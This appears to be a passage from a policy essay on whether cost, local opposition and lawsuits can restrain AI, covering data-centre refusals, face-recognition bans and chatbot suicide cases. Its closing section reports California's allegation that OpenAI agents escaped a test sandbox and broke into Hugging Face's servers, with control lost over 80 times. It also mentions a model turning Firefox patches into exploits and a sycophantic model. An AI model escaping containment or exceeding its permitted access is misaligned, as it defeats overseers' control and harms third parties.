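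No single institution controls AI the way the AEC controlled nuclear explosives in America. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) includes a timeline of the main downloadable models, with releases from at least eight companies in the United States, France and China. The timeline omits several of the strongest developers, which do not release their models for download.

The number of developers also affects whether a substitute displaces the technology itself. Oil replaced the *Savannah*'s reactor and missiles replaced the nuclear-powered bomber, so both substitutes ended that use of nuclear propulsion. The nearest substitute for one company's AI model is usually another company's, so competition can end a product or put its maker out of business without reducing the use of AI.

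AI once fit the older pattern. Maas's examples of abandoned technologies include the Strategic Computing Initiative, a ten-year American military programme to develop "machines that think". The agency in charge cut it in the early 1990s and moved the money to more practical computing. AI was then slow to develop and had few products to pay for it.

### Stopping invention and stopping copies

Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts is more hopeful about restraint, arguing that preventing innovation is much easier than preventing a finished technology from spreading. Most new work in an industry happens in one or a few places that have the right people, money and institutions, and such places are hard to build. When regulation crushes one, the work usually does not simply move abroad. Copying is easier because the designs exist and everyone can see that they work. By Heninger's count, about ten countries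 have nuclear weapons, but only the United States and France developed them independently.

Heninger accepts that AI differs in some ways, since researchers can work remotely and anyone can send a finished model as a file. But at several stages of the chip supply chain, only one or a few companies can do the most advanced work, and the computing power needed to train a leading model is expensive and easy to track. Heninger also expects that progress in methods would slow during a long pause, as money and talent went elsewhere.

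The lag between closed models and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, is a rough measure of how quickly AI spreads. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes an open model's score on a set of tests and finds the first day a publicly available closed model scored as well. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, and the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Several of the main open models since 2024 have come out roughly two to six months after the closed models they matched.

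Other measurements give different figures. Epoch AI, a research group, finds an average lag of four months since January 2026, while Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months from the length of the tasks models can complete. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 sets of tests and finds a gap of four to six months where the questions are public, but eight to ten months where they are private. Public tests may therefore overstate the abilities of open models, perhaps because developers train on similar questions. All these figures leave out models that companies have built but not released, so the full gap is longer.

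The gap has not been closing steadily either. In June 2026, Dborin's *Prediction* extended one trend line and projected that the gap would reach zero on 3 December 2026. On that day, Raschka measured a gap of 93 days. By the measure in *How far behind are open models?*, the gap was smallest around January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model.

These numbers support Heninger's view that spread is hard to prevent. If a company finished a model with a dangerous ability and refused to sell it, that refusal alone would delay the ability's spread by months. Others would probably offer something similar within a year, and anybody could then download it.

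They are much less useful for testing the claim about innovation. Open developers can read the leaders' published research, train on the answers of the leaders' models, and learn from the leaders which methods are worth paying for. If most of their progress comes that way, stopping the leaders would slow open developers too. If it does not, open developers would catch up in a few months and keep advancing. One would expect a lag of a few months in either case, and no leading company has yet stopped for long enough to show which is right.

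The idea that innovation depends on one or two places also looks weaker for AI than for most industries. The best Chinese open model is about three months ahead of the best American one, so a rule that applied only in California would not affect strong developers elsewhere. Control over chips is a better argument for Heninger's position, but that control requires government action and will not come from competition.

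Financial pressure might slow the spread of open models before any government does. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) treats their long-term future as more a question of economics than of ability. When a company gives away its model, other firms can sell access to it, which makes the company's next training run harder to pay for. But Amazon, which has other income, released Ergo despite this problem.

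### Products that did not pay

OpenAI launched an app for its video generator, Sora, in September 2025. People could put themselves into short AI-made videos and share them. The app reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026), but by January downloads had fallen 45 per cent. In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close the app.

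Estimates of Sora's cost vary widely. Outlook Respawn, drawing partly on a Wall Street Journal report, gives a loss of about $1 million a day and a cost of about $1.30 per ten-second clip. Sacra's *Why Sora failed*, an investor research report, puts the cost at $15 million a day. At $1.30 a clip, that would pay for 11.5 million clips daily. The app had about a million daily users at its peak and later fewer than half as many, so users would have had to average at least eleven clips a day. The lower figure is easier to believe, at least for the app's last months.

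Even at $1 million a day, Sora would have cost about $180 million in its first six months, while purchases inside the app brought in $2.1 million. Sora earned more than that because some people got access through their ChatGPT subscriptions, but the gap is very large.

OpenAI could have afforded to lose $1 million a day on Sora, which is less than one per cent of the $45 billion in cash it expects to burn in 2026. It seems to have wanted the chips more than the money. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* reports that before the announcement the company had moved Sora's computing power to a new model for coding and business products, and that it was unwilling to pay to train another video model.

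Dropping Sora freed computing power for other AI. It did not end AI video, because rival models were already ahead, according to industry sources in a Verge report excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Critics had complained that Sora made it harder to judge what was real, but the reported reasons for closing it were commercial. Sora does not meet the test of restraint that Rulison met, because concern for other people does not seem to have helped stop it.

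In 2024 Humane, a start-up that had raised about $230 million, began selling the AI Pin, a small assistant worn on clothing, for $699 plus $24 a month. The Verge reported in August that total sales were only about $9 million and that customers were returning pins faster than new ones were selling. In February 2025 Humane sold most of its assets to the computer maker HP for $116 million and switched the pins off. General Motors gave up a far bigger investment in December 2024, when it stopped funding its Cruise robotaxis after spending more than $10 billion, though an accident had already badly damaged that business.

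### Face recognition and the price of a principle

A company can also give up a product out of concern for other people, and this is easier when the product earns little. In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, three large technology companies stepped back from selling face recognition to the police. IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told Congress that the company no longer offered general-purpose face recognition. Two days later, Amazon suspended police use of its Rekognition software for a year. Microsoft then said that it did not sell face recognition to American police departments and would not until there was a national law.

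The companies had been hearing about the harm for some time. Researchers had shown in 2018 that IBM's and Microsoft's systems were far more likely to misjudge the sex of darker-skinned women than of lighter-skinned men, and campaigners had warned of wrongful arrests and mass surveillance. Withholding the software still counts as restraint, because it worked well enough for police to want it.

Refusing also cost the companies little. The Washington Post reported in 2019 that the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, Amazon's best-known police customer, paid about $7 a month for its searches. Microsoft gave up only possible future sales. All three companies had much larger businesses whose customers and employees might care about the decision, so refusing may even have cost them nothing overall.

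The companies have since kept to their decisions to different degrees:

- Amazon extended its suspension indefinitely in 2021. In 2024 the US Justice Department listed an FBI project that used Rekognition to search images, and Amazon said that this did not break its rule on face recognition.
- IBM signed a contract worth £54.7 million with the British government in 2023 for a biometric system that includes matching faces. It said that the work was consistent with its 2020 position because the system was not for mass surveillance.
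- Microsoft tightened its rule. In 2024 it barred American police departments from using the OpenAI models on its cloud service for face recognition.

IBM's contract is the most revealing of these because of the money involved. IBM had given up only "general purpose" software, which left it free to sell a specific system, and it did so when a government offered a large contract.

Police departments could meanwhile buy from specialists such as Clearview AI, NEC and Idemia. Specialists have no larger business to protect, so they lack the reason that made it easy for Amazon to refuse. The withdrawals may have helped people campaigning for city bans, but they did not take the technology away from the police.

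### What a financial shock would do

The boom depends increasingly on borrowed money. In November 2026 the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". One reason is that data centres often belong to separate companies set up to own them, while the big technology firms promise to lease the space or cover losses. This keeps some of the obligations off the firms' own balance sheets.

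The Bank of England estimates that the largest cloud companies will issue over $305 billion of bonds for AI in 2026, more than double the previous year's amount, and that their debts and other commitments exceed $4 trillion. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports the Bank's warning that these arrangements could come under strain if people came to expect less revenue from AI. That is a real possibility while OpenAI is missing its revenue targets and struggling to raise $20 billion.

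The first effect would be on new data centres. Lenders would charge more or refuse to lend, builders would delay construction, and AI companies would have fewer chips to train the next generation of models. The companies would probably also drop more products like Sora. But they already have a lot of money. One source told Forlini that OpenAI has $130 billion on its balance sheet, enough for nearly three years at the rate it expects to burn cash in 2026. Anthropic had $122 billion even before it sold shares to the public in November.

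If the AI industry crashed, existing models would mostly keep running. A bankrupt developer's creditors would want to sell its chips and models, and a buyer who got them at a discount could charge customers less than the original owner did. A crash could therefore slow the development of new models and make old ones cheaper to use.

Lenders would also choose which uses of AI to cut based on profit rather than harm. A profitable chatbot that made some teenagers miserable would survive, while an expensive tool for finding new antibiotics might not. Once investors regained confidence, they could fund the same projects again. When the American military cut AI funding in the early 1990s, for example, nobody had decided that thinking machines were too dangerous to build, so nobody had to reverse such a decision when the money came back.

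Regulators could use the delay to write rules, but a financial crisis would also give governments a reason to protect a struggling industry.

### Which deployments cost can stop

Cost is most likely to end a deployment that needs a lot of computing or special equipment but whose customers will not pay much, as with Sora and the AI Pin. Sacra estimates that video takes about 100 times as much computing as text, so a companion chatbot that children type to for hours could be profitable at a price that would make a video app lose money. There is little reason to expect cost to remove such chatbots.

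Commercial pressure restrains buyers even less when they do not need to make a profit, as with the navies that kept their reactors. An army that wants autonomous weapons will likewise judge them by their military value. It may reject a weapon that works badly or costs more than a missile that does the same job, but it will not reject one for lack of paying customers.

Some harmful uses of AI are too cheap for cost to prevent. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test in which GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. Each attack cost roughly $1,000. The developer cannot take back a model that people have already downloaded, so they could keep using it even if the developer went bankrupt.

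The release of the strongest models falls somewhere between these cases. Training them is so expensive that few companies can do it, and a shortage of money or chips could delay the next model. But a company that has finished a model has already spent most of the money, and it will lose customers if it delays the release while its rivals catch up.

Rules can change these calculations, as they did for nuclear gas. If a law required companion-chatbot companies to check ages and keep trained staff available for children in distress, each young user would cost more, and some companies would stop serving children. Others might ignore the law and run a downloaded model from abroad.

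## Whether public opposition can restrain AI

People who lived near a planned nuclear blast could sometimes stop it because the company needed land. Neighbours have no such power over a chatbot, which reaches its users over the internet. But AI companies and their customers still need some things that other people can refuse them, and opponents of AI have tried withholding three: sites for data centres, cities' permission for police to use new tools, and the work of writers and actors for film studios.

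### Refusals of data centres

The news outlet Heatmap counted two data centres cancelled after local opposition in 2023, six in 2024 and 25 in 2025, according to Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back*. Heatmap's *Local Opposition to Data Centers Explodes in 2026* (2026) counts at least 20 more in the first three months of 2026. The largest, near Port St. Lucie in Florida, would have used up to a gigawatt of electricity, enough for a mid-sized city. Its developers promised to provide their own water and keep the buildings out of sight of the road. They still lost a planning vote, and withdrew in February after the state's governor proposed regulating AI.

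Data Center Watch, an initiative of the company 10a Labs, reports larger numbers because it includes delays. Its *Q3-Q4 2025 UPDATE* and Fortune (2026) give its figures for 2025, and its *Q1 2026* (2026) gives those for early 2026. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) gives the figures for the next quarter. McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) gives a third count, from the company Relae.

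| Tracker | Period | Projects | Planned investment | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | 2025 | 25 | not given (4.7 gigawatts) | Cancelled |
| Heatmap | January–March 2026 | 20 | $41.7 billion (3.5 gigawatts) | Cancelled |
| Data Center Watch | 2025 | 48 | $156 billion | Blocked or delayed |
| Data Center Watch | January–March 2026 | 75 | $130 billion | Blocked or delayed |
| Data Center Watch | April–June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion | Blocked or delayed |
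| Relae | July–September 2026 | 16 | $64 billion | Stopped |

Of Relae's 16 projects, local governments formally denied seven and ruled out four through zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five. The broader counts need some caution. Exponent (2025) noted that an early Data Center Watch report included large projects that no local group had opposed, some of which their developers had proposed again nearby.

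Many local governments now pause data centre development before anyone proposes a project. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) lists an 18-month pause in Santa Fe County, New Mexico, and one through 2031 in Independence County, Arkansas, where officials were worried about the water supply although nobody had proposed a specific project. In July 2026 New York became the first state to impose a moratorium. WebWire's *First Statewide Moratorium on New Hyperscale Data Centers* reports that the governor suspended state environmental permits for up to a year. The pause covers data centres of 50 megawatts or more, according to Hale's *New York becomes the first US state to ban hyperscaler data centers* (2026).

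On 3 November 2026, data centres lost on all but one of 41 local ballot measures, according to Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*. Ohio had 21 of the measures. Voters in Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, while Granville, Urbana and several other towns banned them altogether. Across all the measures, 77 per cent of voters rejected data-centre development, and citizens had started more than half of the measures, according to Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*.

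Harwood, North Dakota, was the exception, voting 325 to 105 against stricter reviews of large developments. Greenwood (2026), in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*, reports that the mayor disputes that the vote was in favour of data centres. The measure would not have affected the multibillion-dollar data centre the town had already approved.

### Why a refused data centre can move

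A gas company can drill only where there is gas, but many places have the electricity, cooling and fast connection that a data centre needs. Customers seldom know or care which state a chatbot runs in. Developers therefore keep land in several places. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) describes how developers often withdraw before a formal vote, so that opponents elsewhere have no public rejection to cite, and then apply in a friendlier county.

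According to Heatmap, opponents were contesting at least 99 of 770 planned data centre projects, and about 40 per cent of data centres that face sustained opposition are eventually cancelled. If all 99 faced sustained opposition, roughly 5 per cent of the planned projects would be cancelled. Refusals at that rate would almost certainly stop a canal that needed 100 particular sites, but they would rarely stop a developer who needed any 90 of 100 possible sites.

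The projects that Heatmap counted as cancelled in 2025 and early 2026 would, however, have used at least 8.2 gigawatts of electricity, equal to about a tenth of demand from American data centres in 2026. S&P Global put that demand at 82.3 gigawatts, up 28 per cent, or about 18 gigawatts, in a year. If developers kept cancelling projects at the rate of early 2026, the loss would come to 14 gigawatts a year, about three-quarters of that growth.

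But many of those projects might never have been built. Developers have asked American grids to connect more than 1,000 gigawatts of large new loads. Knuhtsen and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, which sells forecasts of data-centre capacity, consider the vast majority of this speculative. Over six months, their forecast for the end of 2026 changed by only about 1 per cent for the data centres that the largest cloud companies build themselves, and by less than 5 per cent for those that other firms build and rent out. They reject the estimate that half of the American capacity due in 2026 would be late or cancelled. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reported a similar one for the whole world.

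Their forecast is good evidence about 2026, but it helps little in judging the effect of refusals. By their own account, a data centre can take more than four years from buying the land to opening, and most of the refused projects would have opened in 2028 or later. A county's refusal in the spring therefore could not have changed the total for that December.

Opposition can also delay a project with money and customers. Oracle planned to deliver a data centre campus in New Mexico to its customer in the first half of 2027. State officials received about 7,155 comments on the permits for the campus's power plants and ordered a public hearing, and the State Land Office refused to let a gas pipeline cross its land. SemiAnalysis now expects the campus to get its first power in 2029. Elsewhere, opposition has failed. The town of Saline, Michigan, voted against a $16 billion data centre, but Fortune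 reports that construction began weeks later.

Companies find it harder to relocate when many places refuse data centres at once. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that the incoming governor of Georgia, a major centre of new construction, has called for a statewide pause. Some leading House Democrats want a national pause, which would leave companies with only their existing sites and whatever they could build abroad. By contrast, Maine's proposed ban, which its governor vetoed in April, would have made almost no difference because developers planned less than 5 megawatts there.

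### City bans on police face recognition

Police departments answer to the cities that fund them, so opponents of face recognition needed a majority on the city council and did not have to persuade a company or block a site. In May 2019, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted 8 to 1 to ban city departments, including the police, from using it. Somerville, Oakland and Berkeley followed the same year, then Boston, New Orleans, Minneapolis and others. Portland, Oregon, also barred private businesses from using it in places open to the public.

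San Francisco gave up little by banning face recognition, because its police had tested the technology between 2013 and 2017 but were not using it when the ban passed. The city's supervisors still had to amend the ban within months because it accidentally covered city-issued iPhones that unlock by recognising their user's face.

Bans on facial recognition were less stable where police wanted the technology more. New Orleans banned it in December 2020, but in July 2022, with murders rising, the council let officers use it to investigate violent crimes. In 2025 the Washington Post reported that the city's police had broken the new rules. For about two years, a private camera network had been scanning faces in the street and sending alerts to officers' phones. Virginia's legislature banned nearly all local police use in 2021, then passed a more permissive law a year later.

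Police could also ask other agencies to run searches for them. The Washington Post found in 2024 that San Francisco officers had requested at least five face searches from outside agencies since the ban, none of which produced a match. Officers in Austin, Texas, had received results from at least 13. These numbers are small compared with those in New York, which has about ten times San Francisco's population. Police there used face recognition in at least 22,000 cases between 2016 and 2019, according to Amnesty International. Even if many requests went unrecorded, the bans probably kept use far below what it would otherwise have been.

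It is harder to tell how bans on police facial recognition affected residents. *Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities* (Johnson et al., 2024) compared 268 cities between 1997 and 2020 and linked the technology to lower rates of homicide and other serious violence. Cities that bought it may also have changed their policing in other ways, which could explain the difference. But if the technology did reduce violence, the cities that banned it gave up something valuable, mostly out of concern for people whom the software might misidentify or track. That would make them better examples of restraint than most of the nuclear cases.

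### What Hollywood's writers and actors won

About 11,500 film and television writers went on strike in May 2023, and AI was one of the main disputes. Their union, the Writers Guild of America, had asked for limits on its use. The studios had offered annual meetings to discuss technology. After 148 days without writers, the studios agreed to these terms:

- AI cannot count as a writer, and text it produces cannot reduce a human writer's credit or pay.
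- A studio must tell writers if material it gives them came from AI.
- A writer may use AI with the studio's consent, but the studio cannot require it.
- The union keeps the right to argue that training AI on its members' scripts is illegal or breaches the contract.

The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, was on strike for 118 days in 2023. It won a rule that studios must get an actor's consent, and usually pay the actor, to create and use a digital replica of that actor. If a studio wants to use a wholly artificial performer, it must notify the union and give it a chance to bargain.

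Neither contract banned AI from film-making or stopped AI companies from training on old films. Studios could still use AI to develop ideas or produce effects. The unions mainly secured their members' pay and control over their own work.

Later contracts for other workers kept much of this approach. The 2024 agreement for film crews bars employers from making employees write AI prompts if doing so would displace other crew members covered by the contract. Video-game performers struck for almost a year before agreeing in 2025 to terms that require consent and disclosure for digital replicas and let performers suspend that consent during a strike. Without the right to suspend consent, a company could keep working by using replicas of the striking performers, which would make strikes much less effective.

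A strike works only while the employer cannot manage without the strikers. If AI could write a popular series alone, a writers' strike would cost the studios less, so unions have reason to secure terms early and may struggle to renew them. Most people whose jobs AI threatens lack the writers' bargaining power. Only about 6 per cent of private-sector workers in the United States belonged to a union in 2024, and programmers, translators and call-centre staff mostly have to accept what their employers decide.

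### Worrying about AI and giving it up

Most adults think AI is developing too fast, according to AP-NORC's October 2026 poll report of the same name. But in the same month's polling, 21 per cent of adults said they had used AI, or planned to, to learn about a candidate or ballot issue. Some people probably belong to both groups, though we can't tell from these two results how many.

Someone can, without hypocrisy, use a chatbot and want the next model to arrive more slowly, which limits what opinion polls and ballot results can show. In an October poll that Trapnell cites, 71 per cent of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on building data centres. A town that refuses a data centre may lose jobs and tax revenue, but its residents avoid the noise and the strain on their water and electricity supplies, and they can still use chatbots that run on computers elsewhere.

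More than a billion people now use AI. None of the votes on data centres was about giving it up, so the results are weak evidence of whether people would. The older cases are not much help either, because hardly anyone was using gas from Plowshare's nuclear blasts when the programme ended. Radium paint was in daily use, and people kept using it until they had a replacement.

### What the midterms changed

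Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and observers disagree about how much AI contributed. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, the law firm WilmerHale emphasises the issue's new prominence. Candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, and the firm expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, judges in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Before the election, Data Center Watch had also found little evidence that data centres consistently determine who wins.

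The two readings differ less about the consequences. Transformer also says that strong AI legislation has become much more likely, though President Trump would still have to sign it. Campaign groups funded by the AI industry did poorly, and those that favoured safety rules did well. Politicians may therefore conclude that opposing the industry is safe, even if few voters chose a candidate because of AI.

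The clearest changes were in offices that regulate electricity. Ruddock reports that Democrats won a third seat on Georgia's five-member utility commission, giving them control of it for the first time since 1996. Data centres' effect on household bills had already been a major issue in the 2025 elections for two of those seats. A commission like this can make data centres pay more for power, which would affect every new project in its area without a separate fight over each site.

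### Visible targets and hidden uses

A serious objection to relying on public opposition is that people oppose what they can see, such as a data centre or a replica of a dead actor on a screen. But an AI company can use its most capable model internally, to write code or design the next model, without asking or telling anyone. If that model helped to build something dangerous, the public would have had no reason to object beforehand. The complaints that led to data centre cancellations were mostly about water and electricity, and a company could address them with better cooling and its own power plant without making its AI any safer.

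The 1963 test ban gives this objection some support. It greatly reduced the fallout that had angered people, but weapons designers kept testing underground.

The usual reply is that opposition affects more than its immediate target, because it changes what legislators will pass. State legislators filed more than 300 bills on data centres in the first six weeks of 2026, according to Data Center Watch, and proposed statewide moratoria in 14 states. A legislator who has learned that voters dislike AI companies may also support rules on testing models or on using them inside laboratories. The test ban offers some support for this, since negotiators later built on it when seeking a complete ban.

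This is plausible, but so far most of the evidence concerns electricity bills and building permits. Legislators tend to respond to the specific complaint voters make. A law that makes data centres pay for new power lines would satisfy many angry voters, and might reduce the pressure for a law on the work AI laboratories do. It will become clearer how much of the anger extends to that work once the new Congress starts voting.

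Employees of AI companies can see uses of the technology that are hidden from the public. In 2018 thousands of Google's employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to help the US military analyse drone footage, and some resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract, but other companies took over the work, and in 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons. Employees of leading AI companies have more power than most workers because few people can do their jobs, but they may lose some of that power as AI takes over more of the research.

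### Which deployments need someone's consent

The public can refuse police face recognition more directly than any other AI deployment. A council can ban it with little effect on residents' daily lives, but the ban has to cover searches by other agencies and private camera networks. A studio also needs consent to use an actor's digital replica, and that consent comes from one identifiable person who has a union's support.

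Companion chatbots for children are harder for opponents to restrict. A school board can keep them off school devices, but only a parent can object to one on a child's own phone, and the parent may not know the app is there. Parents who object can protect their own child but have little effect on the company. To do more, they would have to persuade a legislature, a court or the companies that run the app stores.

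An army that wants autonomous weapons needs money from its legislature and engineers to build them, but not the consent of the people it might use them against, who have the strongest reason to refuse. An AI company also does not need outsiders' consent to release its strongest model, or to use it privately, unless a law requires it.

Both kinds of AI need data centres, so they could slow down if enough places refused new sites. This would also slow AI that helps doctors or translates letters, because a county can approve or reject a data centre but can't choose which models run there. When capacity is short, the company decides which uses to cut. In March 2026, for example, OpenAI chose to close its video app and give the chips to a new model.

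## Whether liability and insurance can restrain AI

Parents can do little to keep a companion chatbot off the market, but they can sue its maker if it harms their child. Several have done so, and one company has since stopped offering open-ended chat to anyone under 18. Insurers have begun to exclude AI from ordinary business policies, much as they exclude nuclear reactors from marine policies, though the AI exclusions have had less effect so far.

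### A mother's suit against Character.AI

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. He had been using Character.AI, an app for talking to AI characters, and had allegedly fallen in love with one based on a figure from *Game of Thrones*. That October, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, its two founders and Google in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. The founders had worked on the underlying technology at Google, which later rehired them.

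The companies asked the court to dismiss the case before hearing any evidence, so Judge Anne Conway had to decide only whether Garcia's allegations, if true, would support a claim. On 21 May 2025 she let the case proceed. She dismissed only the claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*.

The companies had argued that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's words as it protects video games. Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) reports that Conway agreed they could invoke their users' right to receive speech, but was not ready to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. She also exposed the app's maker to strict liability by treating the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of an age check, though not for claims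 about the ideas its characters expressed.

Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, calls the ruling "extremely dangerous" for the whole AI industry. He argues that nobody can discuss a defect in such an app without discussing what the app says, so its design can't be separated from the ideas in its output. He also thought the Constitution forbade compulsory online age checks, so an app could not be defective for lacking one. A month later, the Supreme Court weakened that second objection by upholding a Texas age-check law for pornographic sites.

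Goldman also worried about Conway's decision to let Garcia argue that Google had supplied a component of the app. If other courts adopted that reasoning, a company that licensed its model might have to pay for harm done by whatever its licensees built with it, and it might stop licensing.

No higher court considered these questions. In January 2026 the defendants settled with Garcia and with families in four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. ABC17 News reported that the terms were not immediately available. The U.S. Radium Corporation had also settled its best-known case before a court could rule against it.

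### Closing the chat to under-18s

On 29 October 2025, while Garcia's suit was pending, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. Until then, it would limit them to two hours of chat a day. Afterwards, they could still make stories and videos with the characters.

The company had reasons besides the lawsuits. It mentioned questions from regulators and news reports. The Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry into chatbots and children the month before, and California had just passed a law on companion chatbots, as Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* describes. The day before the announcement, two senators had proposed banning AI companions for minors. But the lawsuits came first and supplied much of the evidence the regulators and senators were reacting to, so they probably deserve a good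 share of the credit.

Character.AI's restriction on teenagers is a better example of restraint than most of the nuclear cases. The product worked well enough that teenagers spent hours on it, the company wanted them as customers, and harm to some of them helped bring about the restriction. But the company said that under-18s made up less than 10 per cent of its users, so it kept most of its business. Teenagers could also use other chatbots. OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for them in August 2026, and two months later the watchdog group Common Sense Media found that some of its protections did not work as intended. The group wanted OpenAI to restrict the chatbot to adults until it had a safe version, according to Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

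### The cases against OpenAI

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, sued OpenAI in August 2025 for wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability. In November, plaintiffs in seven more suits, four of them over suicides, accused the company of releasing its GPT-4o model despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic" (Fortune, 2025). A California court began grouping the cases in February 2026 as *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). There were about two dozen by July, when lawyers told the judge to expect at least 50 (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). By December there were 33 cases.

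OpenAI says that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product, which would take it outside strict product liability, as The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) explains. If the courts agree, the families would have to prove that the company was careless. Conway's ruling helps the families a little, but it came from a federal court in Florida and does not bind a California judge.

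Other suits concern different kinds of harm. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed the schedule on which she reduced the medicine that was keeping her alive. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* calls this an allegation of practising medicine without a licence. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to halt a case centred on the death of a man who had killed his mother and then himself. State courts already had a related case, but it centred on the mother's death (Daily Journal, 2026).

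### What a transcript can prove

A family that sues over a chatbot has the transcript as evidence, as the dial painters had the radium in their bones. Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son Mathias died in Lebanon in April 2026, could count 32 uses of the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" in three of his son's sessions with ChatGPT. His complaint alleges that the chatbot raised dark philosophical ideas unprompted and did not end the conversation when Mathias began to write about suicide.

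A transcript can show what the chatbot wrote, and perhaps that a safeguard failed, but not what the user would have done without the chatbot. Kang (2025), in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*, reports that OpenAI answered the Raine family's suit by arguing that the boy's misuse of ChatGPT had caused his actions.

The families also get little help from statistics. Decay of the jaw was so rare that a few cases among women from one factory pointed to a common cause. Suicide is far more common. At the worldwide rate of about 9 deaths per 100,000 people a year, about 90,000 of a billion chatbot users would die by suicide each year even if chatbots had no effect. A chatbot could cause hundreds of deaths without anyone noticing a change in the total, and many people it had not harmed could also have talked to it shortly before they died.

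Families who sue over chatbots have one advantage over the painters, most of whom lost their right to sue before doctors had identified the disease. Habib sued six months after his son's death.

Liability is harder to prove when the victim never used the chatbot. A woman is suing OpenAI over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, which she says ChatGPT encouraged. OpenAI says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

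### Suing without proof of injury

Legislators can remove the need to prove harm by setting damages for the act itself. A 2008 Illinois law lets people sue a company that collects a scan of their face without consent, for $1,000 or $5,000 per violation, without showing that it hurt them. Facebook agreed to pay $650 million to settle claims under this law over a feature that suggested names for the faces in users' photographs. In November 2021, months after a judge approved the settlement, it shut the feature down and deleted the face data of more than a billion people. Its parent company, Meta, cited public concern about the technology, but the settlement must have made the decision easier.

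Plaintiffs also used the same law to sue Clearview AI, which sells face recognition to the police. In a 2022 settlement, Clearview agreed to stop selling access to its database to most private companies in the United States, and to the police in Illinois for five years, but it kept its other police customers. People who are wrongfully arrested can sue the police directly, and Detroit paid one of them, Robert Williams, $300,000 in 2024. The city's police still use the software, but the city agreed that they would no longer arrest anyone based on a face match alone.

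State attorneys general can also sue without tying the product to a particular death. They can seek penalties against a company for misleading the public, and a court order to make it stop. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states did so on 14 October. They mainly alleged that ChatGPT hurts children and that OpenAI misrepresented its safety. Some of them also asked the courts to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI shows that the models are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Such an order would restrain frontier models far more than any award of damages. A state judge in a consumer case would also have to decide whether a model's values are good enough, which researchers do not know how to measure well.

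The states have some reason for optimism. In August 2026 Meta paid $18 billion and accepted new child-safety measures to settle claims by nearly every state over teenagers' use of social media.

### California and the July break-in

California's case against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026, concerns AI agents that the company never sold. In July, the agents escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. The state alleges that this was foreseeable because OpenAI removes protections from its models while it trains and tests them. It also alleges that OpenAI told officials it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state accuses the company of unfair competition and of being a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct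 that endangers the community.

OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has found in its own models. It says it has published technical and independent reports on the break-in and strengthened its safeguards. If its rivals do have the same problem, a judgment against OpenAI would give them reason to change their testing too.

The financial penalties could be trivial or run to billions of dollars, depending on how a court counts violations. California wants $2,500 for each one. If each of the 80 incidents counted as a violation, the total would be $200,000, which OpenAI expects to burn in less than three minutes. The total could reach billions if the court instead counted every Californian whom the company had misled about safety. The state also wants OpenAI to change the practices at issue and give up its profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California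 sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

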